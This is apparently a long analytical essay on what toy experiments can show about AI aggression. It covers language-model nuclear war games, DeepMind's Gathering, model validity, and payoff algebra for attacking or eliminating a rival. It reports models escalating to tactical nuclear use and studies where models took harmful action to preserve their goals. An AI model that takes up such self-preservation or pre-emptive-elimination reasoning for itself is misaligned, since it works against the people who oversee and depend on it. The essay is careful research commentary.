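A similar imbalance affects the analysis of the agents' private reasoning. Chupilkin sorted every entry by its main argument. In the baseline, cooperation under an unknown horizon was the most common, at 50.8%, compared with 27.9% for caution and pre-emption, even though 65% of games ended in war. The likely reason is that a peaceful game produced 20 entries, two for each period, while a war in the first period produced only two. The 28 peaceful games would have supplied about 84% of all entries, and 20 of those games were Sonnet's. The percentages therefore describe what agents wrote in long games much better than why wars started.

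The entries also contain terms such as "maximin" and "subgame-perfect", and models trained on realist and game-theoretic texts may be repeating those theories rather than providing independent evidence for them.

### Nuclear crises and the character of the players

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of countries in simplified conflict scenarios and found that several tended to escalate. Those models are now obsolete, and the scenarios gave them little chance to build a reputation or learn about an opponent.

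Kenneth Payne, the strategy scholar who wrote about DeepMind's apple game in 2017, tried to provide both in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

In the three phases of each turn, the model assesses the situation and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, and then announces what it intends to do while privately choosing an action, which may be different. The 30 possible actions range from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war, and the model sees them as descriptions without numbers. Both sides move at once. A nuclear-level action has a small chance of turning out more extreme than the model chose, and only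 the side responsible knows that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Payne concludes that the actors' characteristics mattered more than structural incentives. His clearest example is a crisis over an alliance, which different pairs of models played under the same conditions. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory. Payne argues that if structure decided the outcome, states with the same capabilities should have behaved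 alike.

The models do seem to differ. The prompts assigned the leaders' personalities, one cautious and concerned with his image, the other unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and this could explain the differences. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is a good answer about the differences between models, but it doesn't cover what they had in common. Both leaders' profiles stress the need to look strong or to challenge a rival, which may be part of why no model ever made a concession.

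The claim that character outweighed structure is harder to support. Payne gave the two countries the same basic military profiles throughout, so military power barely varied. The experiment can therefore show that other things matter too, but it can't measure how much military power matters.

Payne's own results also show that the situation had a large effect. Nine of the games had no deadline and twelve had one. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. On a scale that runs to 1,000, the median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900, which is above a threat of strategic nuclear attack. The model was the same, so its character can't explain the change. Payne counts the deadline as "temporal framing" and treats its effect as further evidence against structural realism. The effect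 is evidence against a theory in which only military power matters, but the time left is part of the situation, and a player that will lose for good on turn 20 has a different incentive from one that can hope to recover. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so the stories may account for some of the effect.

Payne also takes GPT-5.2's losses in open-ended games to confirm Mearsheimer's prediction that others will exploit states that show restraint. The game's rules make this outcome nearly inevitable. After each turn, territory moves towards the side that escalated more, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models by escalating further than they did. Under a rule that left both sides worse off whenever either escalated, GPT-5.2's restraint might have looked like good strategy.

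The two language-model studies differ on which models are aggressive. Across the four versions of Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war in 96% of its games and Sonnet in 32.5%. In Payne's open-ended crises, GPT-5.2 was the restrained player, while Payne calls Claude Sonnet 4 a "calculating hawk". GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different versions, which may explain part of the reversal.

The models' stated reasons suggest another explanation. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was to avoid the worst outcome, which in Chupilkin's game is being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5.2's stated aim in the alliance crisis was to keep "nuclear thresholds distant". The same caution could produce a first strike in one game and restraint in the other, depending on which outcome the rules make worst. If so, GPT's aggression or restraint in one experiment doesn't predict how it will behave in another, let alone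 how a future system would behave in a real conflict.

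## What kinds of conclusion can a toy experiment support?

If one developer's models attack at once in one game and show restraint in another, neither game is a good basis for a forecast. Either may still support a more modest conclusion. People who cite experiments on artificial aggression tend to run together four claims, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Possibility: agents can come to attack each other without any reward for attacking.
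2. Mechanism: a particular process, such as competition for apples, makes them attack.
3. Direction: changing one factor makes attacks more common, or less common.
4. Rate: future AI systems will fight each other with a certain frequency.

### What each claim needs

A possibility claim needs only one clear case. The Gathering agents earned nothing for a hit and still learned to use the beam, which shows that at least some learned agents attack without being rewarded for it. The experimenter has to check that the rules contain no hidden reward for attacking and that the agents attack more often than their random moves alone would produce. The experiment doesn't have to be realistic to support this kind of claim.

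To support a claim about mechanism, an experimenter has to remove the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the attacks stop. Leibo and colleagues partly did this with their richest worlds, where a rival didn't reduce the number of apples an agent could collect and the agents were mostly peaceful. A more direct test would keep apples scarce and add a rival that moves around the map but can't collect any. If the agents left it alone, competition for apples would be the cause. If they kept shooting it, they would have some other reason, or would be firing because no other action would have earned them more reward at that moment.

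A claim about the direction of an effect needs repeated comparisons between two conditions, preferably with several kinds of agent. In Chupilkin's war game, for example, adding a third agent raised the war rate in all four models. An experimenter can know the direction without knowing the mechanism. Fewer of Chupilkin's games ended in war when agents had a channel for messages, but nearly all of that effect appeared before any agent had read a message. Knowing only the direction doesn't tell you where else the effect will hold. Scarcity made agents in Gathering shoot more, yet agents in the commons game kept shooting when apples were plentiful. Someone who expected shooting to fall with plenty would have been wrong about the commons game, but might have predicted both results by knowing that agents remove rivals who reduce their harvest.

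There is some evidence about how often an effect keeps its direction when an experiment is repeated on a different kind of subject. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which Cui and colleagues repeated 156 human experiments with language models as the subjects. Between 73% and 81% of the main effects replicated, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. That is fairly good for main effects, but conflict seems to involve many interactions (how much scarcity matters depends on patience and memory, for instance). Language models are at least trained on a great deal of writing about people, and nobody knows whether today's models resemble future AI systems as closely as they resemble people.

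A claim about how often future AI systems will attack needs a fair sample of those systems and the situations they will face, which nobody can collect. The Tokyo grid world shows how easily a rate can change, since GPT-4o attacked far less often once the prompt called the world a game. Even with thousands of trials to measure both rates precisely, the researchers would not have known which prompt is more like the circumstances of a future system.

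A pattern can carry over from one setting to another even when its frequency changes. Deck and colleagues had language-model agents repeat a classic experiment in which people agree on a rule for distributing income before they know how well off they will be. Human and AI groups both preferred the rule that maximises total income while guaranteeing a minimum to the worst-off. But the AI groups chose it far more uniformly, and their judgements shifted with the model and with the language in which the researchers had written the agents' personas.

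### Schelling's coins

Economists have long built highly unrealistic models, and philosophers of science have argued about what such models teach. Their standard example comes from Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). Schelling asks the reader to mark out a board of 8 by 8 squares and scatter dimes and pennies over it, leaving some squares empty. Dimes stand for people in one group and pennies for people in another. A person is content if, for example, at least a third of their neighbours belong to their own group, so someone with eight neighbours needs only three from that group. The reader moves each discontented person's coin to the nearest empty square where that person would be content, even if this makes others discontented, and repeats this until everyone is content. The coins strongly tend to end up in sharply separate blocks, even though each person would be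 content to be in the minority among their neighbours.

The economist Robert Sugden repeated Schelling's coin exercise on a computer and got the same result. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) reads Schelling as claiming that segregation happens, that people dislike being heavily outnumbered, and that this dislike tends to cause the segregation. The coin exercise supports only the third claim. For the first two, Schelling relies on informal evidence from outside the model.

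Schelling could point to American cities that were already segregated, and his coins suggested a cause. A parallel argument about AI would start from fighting among AI systems and explain it by scarcity and the lack of any authority above them. But there have been no wars among autonomous AI systems to explain, so anyone who argues from Gathering to the future has to reason from a cause that may one day be present to an effect that nobody has observed. This is harder, because something else may prevent the effect even when the cause is present.

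Sugden's second example, George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, shows how completely that can happen. In the model, owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Owners sell only if the price p is at least what the car is worth to them, so the cars on sale are worth p/2 to their owners on average. Buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does, so the average car on sale is worth 3p/4 to them. That is less than p at every price, so nobody buys. Real people do buy used cars. Sugden takes the model to show, in extreme form, a tendency that real markets have more mildly. Akerlof describes institutions that counteract it, such as guarantees and brand names. Gathering may also show an extreme form of a real tendency, one that inspection or enforceable contracts could counteract among AI systems.

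Sugden acknowledges a weakness in this defence. It would look like pseudo-science to a follower of Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be open to refutation, because its users can count any market that resembles the model as confirmation and explain away any other by pointing to a counteracting institution. Realists would have the same problem if they counted every toy war as support for their theory and attributed every toy peace to special circumstances.

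### Can a model that resembles nothing teach anything?

Philosophers disagree about how a board of coins can support any claim about a city. Sugden treats the board as an invented city rather than a simplified real one. We draw conclusions about real cities from it by induction, and the more credible it is that such a city could have existed, the more confident we can be. In a passage that the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling* quotes, Sugden says that for the city to be credible, the assumptions must be consistent and must also fit what is known about causes in the real world. The philosopher Uskali Mäki instead sees the board as closer to a laboratory. Its unrealistic assumptions (no large differences in income or price, no forced zoning, no collective action) remove other influences so that we can study a single causal connection.

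How we should check Gathering depends on which account is right. If the game isolates one cause, we need to know whether adding back what it leaves out would change the result. Some additions probably would, since in other games agents with memory learned to cooperate under payoffs that led simpler learners to defect. If Gathering is an invented world, we need to know how credible it is and how similar to ours. As Hoyningen-Huene (2018) points out in *Sugden on Economic Models*, Sugden's account requires a significant similarity between the two worlds before we can draw conclusions about the real one. Two foragers that can't remember or talk are a credible picture of trial-and-error learning, but a much less credible picture of systems that keep records and negotiate.

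Some philosophers defend models that lack this similarity. Grüne-Yanoff's *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* discusses models of merely possible processes and distinguishes five ways to learn from them. The most obvious is that showing something is possible can weaken a belief that it is impossible. For example, the coins are a reason to doubt that a sharply divided city must contain many people who want to live apart.

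A sceptic can reply that almost anything happens in some imaginary world, and that the result should change our view of Chicago only if Chicago shares the features that produced it. The model would then have to resemble the city after all. I think this reply succeeds against most uses of the coins, but not against the weakest claim about artificial aggression. A Gathering agent is itself a learned agent, so it can refute a general statement about what learned agents never do, whether or not it resembles other systems. Resemblance becomes necessary again when someone claims that the same mechanism will operate in those systems.

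A well-tested theory behind the experiments would help. An astronomer who treats a planet as a single point can use Newton's mechanics to calculate the resulting error. No comparably well-tested theory covers how learned agents treat each other, so nobody can calculate what difference Gathering's omissions make. Without such a theory, the game can show how conflict might arise, but we need evidence from other systems to tell whether it does arise that way.

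### "Nothing at all"

The DeepMind agents fired much more in some worlds than in others. Loukides wrote that this result tells us "nothing at all" because the game allowed agents to shoot. But it allowed shooting in every world, so the permission can't explain the difference.

Loukides thought the only interesting question such a game could answer was whether AI systems are more willing than people to shoot. He guessed that people would shoot more readily. Answering that question requires comparing how often each shoots, and DeepMind's experiment had no human players. Loukides is therefore right that the experiment doesn't answer his question, but DeepMind's team had asked a different one.

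*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, called it fairly obvious why the agents cooperate in one game and cooperate less in the other. But the post reports that more complex strategies brought more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, when the opposite happened. Since a knowledgeable reader could find the reverse of the result obvious, the experiment was probably worth running.

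Leibo and colleagues say they wanted to describe what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule, not to prescribe what an agent should do. They compare their games with Schelling's examples, including his opening one about where people sit in a lecture hall, which they see as behaviour that people learn over repeated encounters. Judged by that descriptive aim, the experiment did teach something that payoff tables could not. Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a theorist with only the payoff tables would treat them as the same game, but larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

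Leibo and colleagues claim more in their public post, where they write that such models make it possible to test policies on simulated systems of interacting agents, "both human and artificial", and may help us to understand and control the economy or traffic. Those uses would require evidence that changes which reduce aggression among the simulated gatherers also reduce it among drivers or traders, and the experiment provides none.

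### Peaceful agents prove no more than violent ones

The same limits apply to peaceful results. Claude's agents committed no recorded crimes in Emergence World, and agents with memory learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These results refute the claim that self-interested agents always end up in conflict. Like the Gathering results, though, they are a poor basis for predicting whether future AI systems will fight.

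Bayes' rule shows why nobody can accept one kind of forecast and dismiss the other. The odds of future conflict after an experiment are

odds before × P(result | future conflict) / P(result | no future conflict).

Suppose that toy agents attack in 60% of experiments if future systems are going to fight, and in 50% if they aren't. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of conflict should raise that to about 55% after seeing an attack, or lower it to about 44% after seeing a peaceful result. If the two percentages were equal, neither result should change anyone's mind. A reader who is reassured by the peaceful towns is assuming that toy behaviour is connected to future behaviour, and so should also be somewhat alarmed by the violent ones.

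The two shifts needn't be the same size. A result is more surprising, and so potentially more informative, when the game's rules give agents little incentive to produce it, as when agents stay peaceful even though attacking is well rewarded. This applies equally to optimists and pessimists.

Even a system that sometimes attacks can also produce a long series of peaceful runs if its attacks are rare. One that attacks in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without an attack. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, therefore recommends trying to provoke rare failures, for instance by adding a malfunctioning agent, over simply repeating normal runs. Someone responsible for real systems may also have good reason to guard more heavily against war than against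 needless caution, because war would do more harm, though that doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

### Construct, content and external validity

AI evaluation researchers have borrowed terms from psychological testing for the ways a measurement can mislead. *Construct validity* is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. Gathering's "aggressiveness" measure has a problem here because it includes shots aimed at nobody. *Content validity* is whether a test covers all the important parts of that thing. An accurate count of punches, thefts and arsons could still leave out threats, blackmail and votes to delete a rival. *External validity* is whether a result holds outside the experimental setting. For example, Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised Prisoner's Dilemma would also be greedy in a complicated negotiation over resources.

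A possibility claim needs a valid measure of attack but hardly any external validity. A claim about the rate of future conflict needs all three kinds of validity.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to research on a related danger. It defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system. The review covers 19 influential studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 pairs of study and property. Three reviewers scored each pair independently and settled most differences by majority.

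| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

The reviewers conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They stress that this label describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability, so weak evidence doesn't mean low risk. They also think good external validity may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would create realistic conditions for testing them. The same surely applies to war between capable AI systems.

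The eight properties leave out conflict between AI systems, but one of them, self-preservation, is close to the wish to survive that realists describe. Both studies of self-preservation were rated "caution" on every criterion. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in a scenario where harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem in front of them. A similar doubt applies to the Tokyo experiment with two starving agents.

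Almost 79% of the individual ratings were "caution", and the external-validity scores barely differ between studies, so they can't show whether an elaborate simulation predicts real behaviour better than a simple game. All three reviewers agreed on 60% of the scores. Their consistency was only 0.24 out of a possible 1 on a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, but 0.67 on another that handles such lopsided ratings better. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, and striking findings attract more attention than null results. They assessed systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

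Making toy experiments richer may not improve their external validity. Reid and colleagues point out that as a simulation becomes more complex, it looks more like real systems in general but gets harder to calibrate to any one of them. An experimenter can vary each of Gathering's handful of settings in turn, but Emergence World has far more parts, any of which could be wrong in a way that matters. A simulation of future AI systems can't be calibrated against them because they don't exist yet.

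Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for the gap between simulation and real use with a safety factor, as engineers do. If a failure occurs at rate p in simulation, the tester expects a rate of p × n in real use, with a larger n for a less trustworthy simulation. They intend this for agents that a single organisation controls, where a pilot project can show whether n was about right. It works less well for forecasts of conflict between independent systems, because there is no comparable pilot to check n. It also can't correct for a failure that never appears in the simulation, because p is then zero and so is p × n.

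## How would permanent elimination and longer horizons change the incentive to attack?

A tagged agent in Gathering returns after a fixed number of frames, and at the default discount factor, agents give very little weight to a reward several hundred steps away. A serious conflict between AI systems could eliminate one of them permanently, and the systems might care about a much more distant future. A longer horizon can favour either peace or attack, depending on what the winner gains, although both changes seem as if they should make attacks more likely.

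### One condition for both changes

Suppose an agent with one rival chooses between lasting peace and an attack now. Peace pays R in every period. An attack pays T in the period when it happens and V in every later period. Writing d for the discount factor, peace is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d),

and an attack is worth

T + dV + d²V + … = T + dV/(1 − d).

Multiplying both by 1 − d shows that attack beats restraint when

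(1 − d)T + dV > R.

The left side is a weighted average of T and V, with weight d on V. As d rises from near 0 to near 1, the agent's decision shifts from mostly comparing the immediate payoff of attacking, T, with the payoff of peace, R, to mostly comparing the payoff after the attack, V, with R. The same algebra applies if d is the chance that the interaction continues for another period, which is how most laboratory experiments create a longer or shorter future.

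| Invented payoffs | T | R | V | Attack pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War wins nothing lasting | 5 | 3 | 0 | d is below 0.4 |
| War removes a rival for good | 2 | 3 | 4 | d is above 0.5 |

In the first case, the attacker gets 5 at once and nothing afterwards. Attack pays if 5(1 − d) > 3, so peace holds once d reaches 0.4. In the second case, the attacker gets only 2 in the first period but then earns 4 per period instead of 3. Attack pays if 2 + 2d > 3, which means d must exceed 0.5. Patience therefore favours peace when attacking brings no lasting gain, but it favours attack when the survivor earns more per period alone than it would at peace with its rival.

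Gathering resembles the second case, which fits the finding that more patient agents used the beam more. But removing another agent doesn't always raise V above R. A wolf in Wolfpack that permanently lost its partner would also lose the bonus for joint captures with it, so V would be below R and a very patient wolf should want its partner alive. Whether future AI systems are more like gatherers or wolves depends on how much they would gain from each other's work, which can't be determined from the condition.

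Permanence has a separate effect. Suppose the rival in the second case returns after a while and peace resumes as if nothing had happened. The attacker loses 1 at once and gains 1 for each period the rival is absent. For the attack to be worthwhile, d must exceed about 0.62 if the absence lasts two periods and 0.51 if it lasts five, which is already close to the 0.5 threshold for permanent removal. Making the removal permanent therefore hardly changes which agents have a reason to attack, but it gives patient agents a much stronger reason. With d at 0.99, the net gain is about 3.9 from a five-period absence and 98 from permanent removal.

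A real rival would probably still resent the attack when it returned, so the comparison understates the difference. Permanent removal also gets rid of the agent most likely to take revenge.

The condition assumes that the attacker always wins, that nobody strikes back, and that no third party joins in or takes the spoils. T and V can account for the chance of losing and the damage from retaliation if they are averages over everything that might follow an attack. Third parties are harder to include because they make their own choices.

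### Why patience usually favours peace

In the first case, V is low because the victim survives and stops cooperating. A player that expects to meet its partner many more times therefore has more to lose by cheating today. This is the usual argument for why a long future helps, and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made it famous as "the shadow of the future."

In one example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If one defection makes the partner defect forever, V is 1 and the condition becomes 5(1 − d) + d > 3, so defection is the better choice only if d is below 0.5.

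Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a well-known version in 1986. Roughly, if players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it can secure alone, because they can punish whoever departs from it. Patient players can therefore sustain cooperation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are, since neither gains by being the only one to stop.

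The theorem also assumes that the same players go on playing the same game. An attack that eliminates the victim breaks this assumption, and the victim can no longer punish the attacker. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, make this point about their own model, in which patience leads to war. They say their result contrasts with the folk theorem but doesn't contradict it.

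Longer horizons can discourage or encourage attack, and the First World War offers examples of both. Axelrod argued that prolonged contact between the same units in the trenches led them to hold back. A unit that shelled the men opposite could expect shells in return, and killing some of them would not remove the enemy's army. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the chance of eventual, long-lasting dominance helped keep the governments fighting even after stalemate was obvious. Soldiers and governments could both consider the future and reach opposite conclusions, because only the governments could hope to win something lasting.

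### War as an investment

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that war can occur without mistakes or hidden information. If an advantage over an opponent today leads to another tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound. Opponents who settle peacefully share what is available now but give up the chance of a permanent advantage.

McBride and Skaperdas turned a version of this argument into a laboratory game. Two people compete for 100 points per round, and each spends 30 points to stay armed. If both choose "split", they share the points equally and net 20 each, in this round and any later ones. If either chooses "flip", the computer picks a winner at random. Fighting destroys 30 points, so the winner nets 40 in the first round and the loser is down 30. In every later round, the winner gets all 100 points without spending any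 on arms, and the loser gets nothing.

The attack condition applies to the expected values of these payoffs. A flip yields an average of (40 − 30)/2 = 5 in the first round and 50 in each later round, while a split yields 20 per round. With T = 5, R = 20 and V = 50, fighting has the higher expected payoff when d exceeds one third.

The two economists tested this on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They told each pair the chance of another round and then asked for one choice that settled the whole match.

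| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Players choosing to fight | Matches settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future clearly produced more conflict. McBride and Skaperdas took their three continuation probabilities from an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in which a higher chance of continuing had led people to cooperate *more* in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The opposite results are good evidence that the effect of a longer future depends on the game rather than on a general tendency of patient people to be peaceful.

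Whether the expected gain from fighting was positive mattered more than how large it was. Between the second and third rows, that gain rises from 15 points to 75, but the share of fighters rises by only three percentage points. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some people disliked the risk, since a fighter has an even chance of ending with a loss. Each pair had only one decision per match and saw the neutral words "split" and "flip", so the experiment measures how people respond to an incentive, with no role for trust, anger or retaliation.

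If their payoffs and everything else stay the same, but the two sides are no longer equally likely to win, a player in a one-round match gains by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 71%. When each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, a 30% chance of winning is enough. A patient agent may therefore have reason to start a war it will probably lose, provided that losing is no worse than it is here and the other side offers nothing better than an equal split.

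Much of the incentive to attack in this game comes from the fee of 30 per round that players pay to stay armed during peace. Without it, each player would get 50 per round from peace, while fighting would be worth 35 in the first round and 50 afterwards, so no value of d below 1 would justify an attack. A commitment problem prevents this better peace, because neither side can make a binding promise to disarm. For AI systems, an enforceable limit on defence spending might therefore do more for peace than making them less patient.

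Another experiment on this game, *The Costs of Conflict*, challenges a different assumption in McBride and Skaperdas's model, that war destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides have armed. It argues that it is more reasonable to assume destruction grows with armament, and that cooperation then becomes more likely. Heavy weapons would lower T in the condition by making war more destructive. But they would also keep using up resources during peace, so which effect is larger depends on how fast the damage grows.

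### Striking before a rival grows

McBride and Skaperdas's two players start as equals and stay that way unless they fight, but many arguments about war concern a side that expects to become weaker. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that such a side may attack even if both sides know all the facts and war wastes resources. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) turned Fearon's model into an experiment to study the effect of a longer future.

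Players A and B share a resource worth 1 in each period. A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights. Fighting costs B an amount c, and the winner then owns the whole resource for as long as the game lasts. A would win with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂, which is larger, in every later one. Both players know this. B will fight in the first period, whatever A offers, if

dp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)².

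Tingley set p₁ at 0.3, p₂ at 0.7 and c at 0.2, which puts the threshold at d = 0.5. Above that threshold, no offer A can make is good enough to stop B from fighting. With d at 0.7, for example, B can expect about 2.1 in total from fighting at once. If A instead hands over the entire resource for the first period, B can expect only about 1.6, because A is the stronger side from the second period on and will then offer only 0.24 per period. A would like to promise more, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise. With d at 0.3, the later periods matter so little that B does better to accept any first offer above about 0.73 than to fight.

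Each condition had 36 participants, who played the whole experiment twice. In the first run, B rejected 54% of opening offers with the long future and 55% with the short one. In the second, B rejected 63% with the long future and 51% with the short one, a difference in the predicted direction that chance could fairly easily produce (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). Many offers were too low for B to accept in either condition, which makes any effect of the longer future harder to detect. Among offers of 0.7 or more in the second run, B rejected 61% with the long future and 35% with the short one, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

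Tingley thinks the participants were learning the logic of the game. In a follow-up, students who had heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an opening offer than students who hadn't, but the 95% interval runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. Although the lecture covered cooperation, it didn't make students noticeably more peaceful.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) made such shifts in power central to the explanation of war. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that longer horizons can also do harm, because each side gains more by holding out for better terms when an agreement will last longer. In a passage that Tingley quotes, Fearon predicts more costly standoffs among leaders who discount the future relatively little. He also says that this is hard to test with real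 leaders, because so many things affect how much they value the future. Toy experiments have an advantage here, because a researcher who trains artificial agents can set their discount factor.

Power could shift further and faster among AI systems than among states if one system gained much more computing power or a better successor. In the model, such a shift is dangerous only if the side losing power can see it coming, can still win now, and can't get a binding guarantee about the future.

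### Language models and the chance of another round

Researchers have also varied how long language models can expect a game to last, mostly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments with ten hand-written strategies such as tit-for-tat. The payoffs were the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, so permanent punishment makes cooperation worthwhile once d reaches 0.5. Each match could end after any round, with a probability given in the prompt.

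| Chance that a match ends after each round | d | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's choices followed the theory closely, with cooperation collapsing as the chance of another round fell from 0.75 to 0.25. GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose slightly instead. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat this as a failure to adapt, and the results partly support them, since the model kept cooperating when it should have expected to be exploited. But the apparent rise may only reflect shorter matches. At a 75% chance of ending after each round, matches last 1.33 rounds on average, so three quarters of all moves are opening moves. A model that always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later would look more cooperative simply because it has fewer chances to retaliate.

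Each tournament ran once, and after every phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini disappeared after the second phase, and Gemini ended up playing mostly against copies of itself and one strategy that opens by defecting. Gemini's 2% may therefore be partly due to its opponents. GPT-4o mini's disappearance also doesn't show how models respond to the threat of elimination. The models were told to maximise their score and given information about the current match, and no player could remove another by defecting.

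A fairer comparison would separate the chance of another round from the number of rounds. Dal Bó did this with people and found that they cooperated more when the game might continue than when it had a fixed length, even if the average number of rounds was the same. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses the same design for language models. It gives some of them a continuation chance of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and tells others that they will play exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the average lengths of games with those chances.

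Models also cooperate when they are told nothing about when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), they played 15 rounds with the same payoffs, could send each other messages and saw only the number of the current round. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. Agents in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* were far less peaceful when the end was unknown, perhaps partly because an attack in that game left nobody able to retaliate. The models, the wording and the opportunity to send messages also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

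None of these games lets a language model eliminate its rival and then keep collecting a larger reward. Their results are therefore relevant only to the first case of the attack condition, in which patience makes peace more likely.

### What death means in training

A reinforcement-learning agent has no built-in representation of death. The learning rule that Leibo and colleagues used estimates an action's value by adding the discounted value of the next situation to the reward just received. If the action leads to the agent's death, there is no next situation, so the standard treatment is to set that value to zero. The estimate then moves towards the last reward alone. The program resets the world and starts a new episode with the same network, which keeps everything it has learned.

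An agent that dies therefore loses exactly the future reward it would otherwise have expected, and the size of that loss depends on the discount factor. In the invented world with scarce apples from earlier, an agent collects 0.1 apples per step while its rival is present. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth 10 apples. It loses about 4 of them if it is removed for 50 steps and all 10 if it dies. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future is worth 1 apple, and the first 50 steps account for 99.5% of that, so it would hardly behave differently if tagging became permanent. Patient agents should respond much more, both by avoiding hits and by trying harder to remove the rival, because the rival's permanent absence is also worth 10 apples instead of 4.

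If making tagging permanent doesn't change the agents' behavior, the reason could just as easily be that they discount future rewards too heavily for permanence to affect their choices as that elimination doesn't matter.

If an agent loses a point at every step and has no way to earn any, it will learn to die as soon as possible, because the zero it gets after elimination is better than any future in which it survives. A designer can make agents more cautious by subtracting, say, 50 points for a death, but how strongly they avoid elimination then depends largely on the number the designer chose.

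The reset matters in a different way. The policy places no value on the next episode, so from its point of view the end of an episode is final. The training procedure, however, can use thousands of deaths to find out which actions lead to them. A system facing permanent elimination in the world would have no such series of attempts. It would have to avoid the first real instance by generalising from training, planning ahead or learning from what happened to others. Training results may therefore overstate how well an agent would judge the danger. They don't tell us whether its errors would make it too timid or too aggressive. (A back-up copy would bring the real situation closer to training, at least for an agent that had one.)

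In the Tokyo grid world and Emergence World, language models controlled the characters, and a dead character stopped receiving prompts. The models weren't learning from rewards during play, so they couldn't learn to avoid death by receiving a reward of zero. Only their understanding of the text could deter them from dying.

### Fear of being eliminated first

An agent that would gain nothing from conquest may still attack because it fears its rival. In a *preventive* attack, like B's in Tingley's game, an agent fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In a *pre-emptive* attack, an agent expects its rival to strike soon and wants to strike first, whether or not the rival is growing stronger.

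Permanent elimination makes pre-emption more tempting, which a small extension of the attack condition can show. Let q be the chance that the rival attacks in any given period. A successful attack eliminates the victim, which gets nothing from then on, and an agent that decides to attack always gets its blow in first. Restraint is then worth

(1 − q)R / (1 − d(1 − q)).

Let R be 3, T be 2 and V be 2.5. Both results of attacking are worse than peace, so an agent that expected no attack would never attack, however patient it was.

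| Discount factor | Value of safe peace | Value of attacking | Attack pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 14% |
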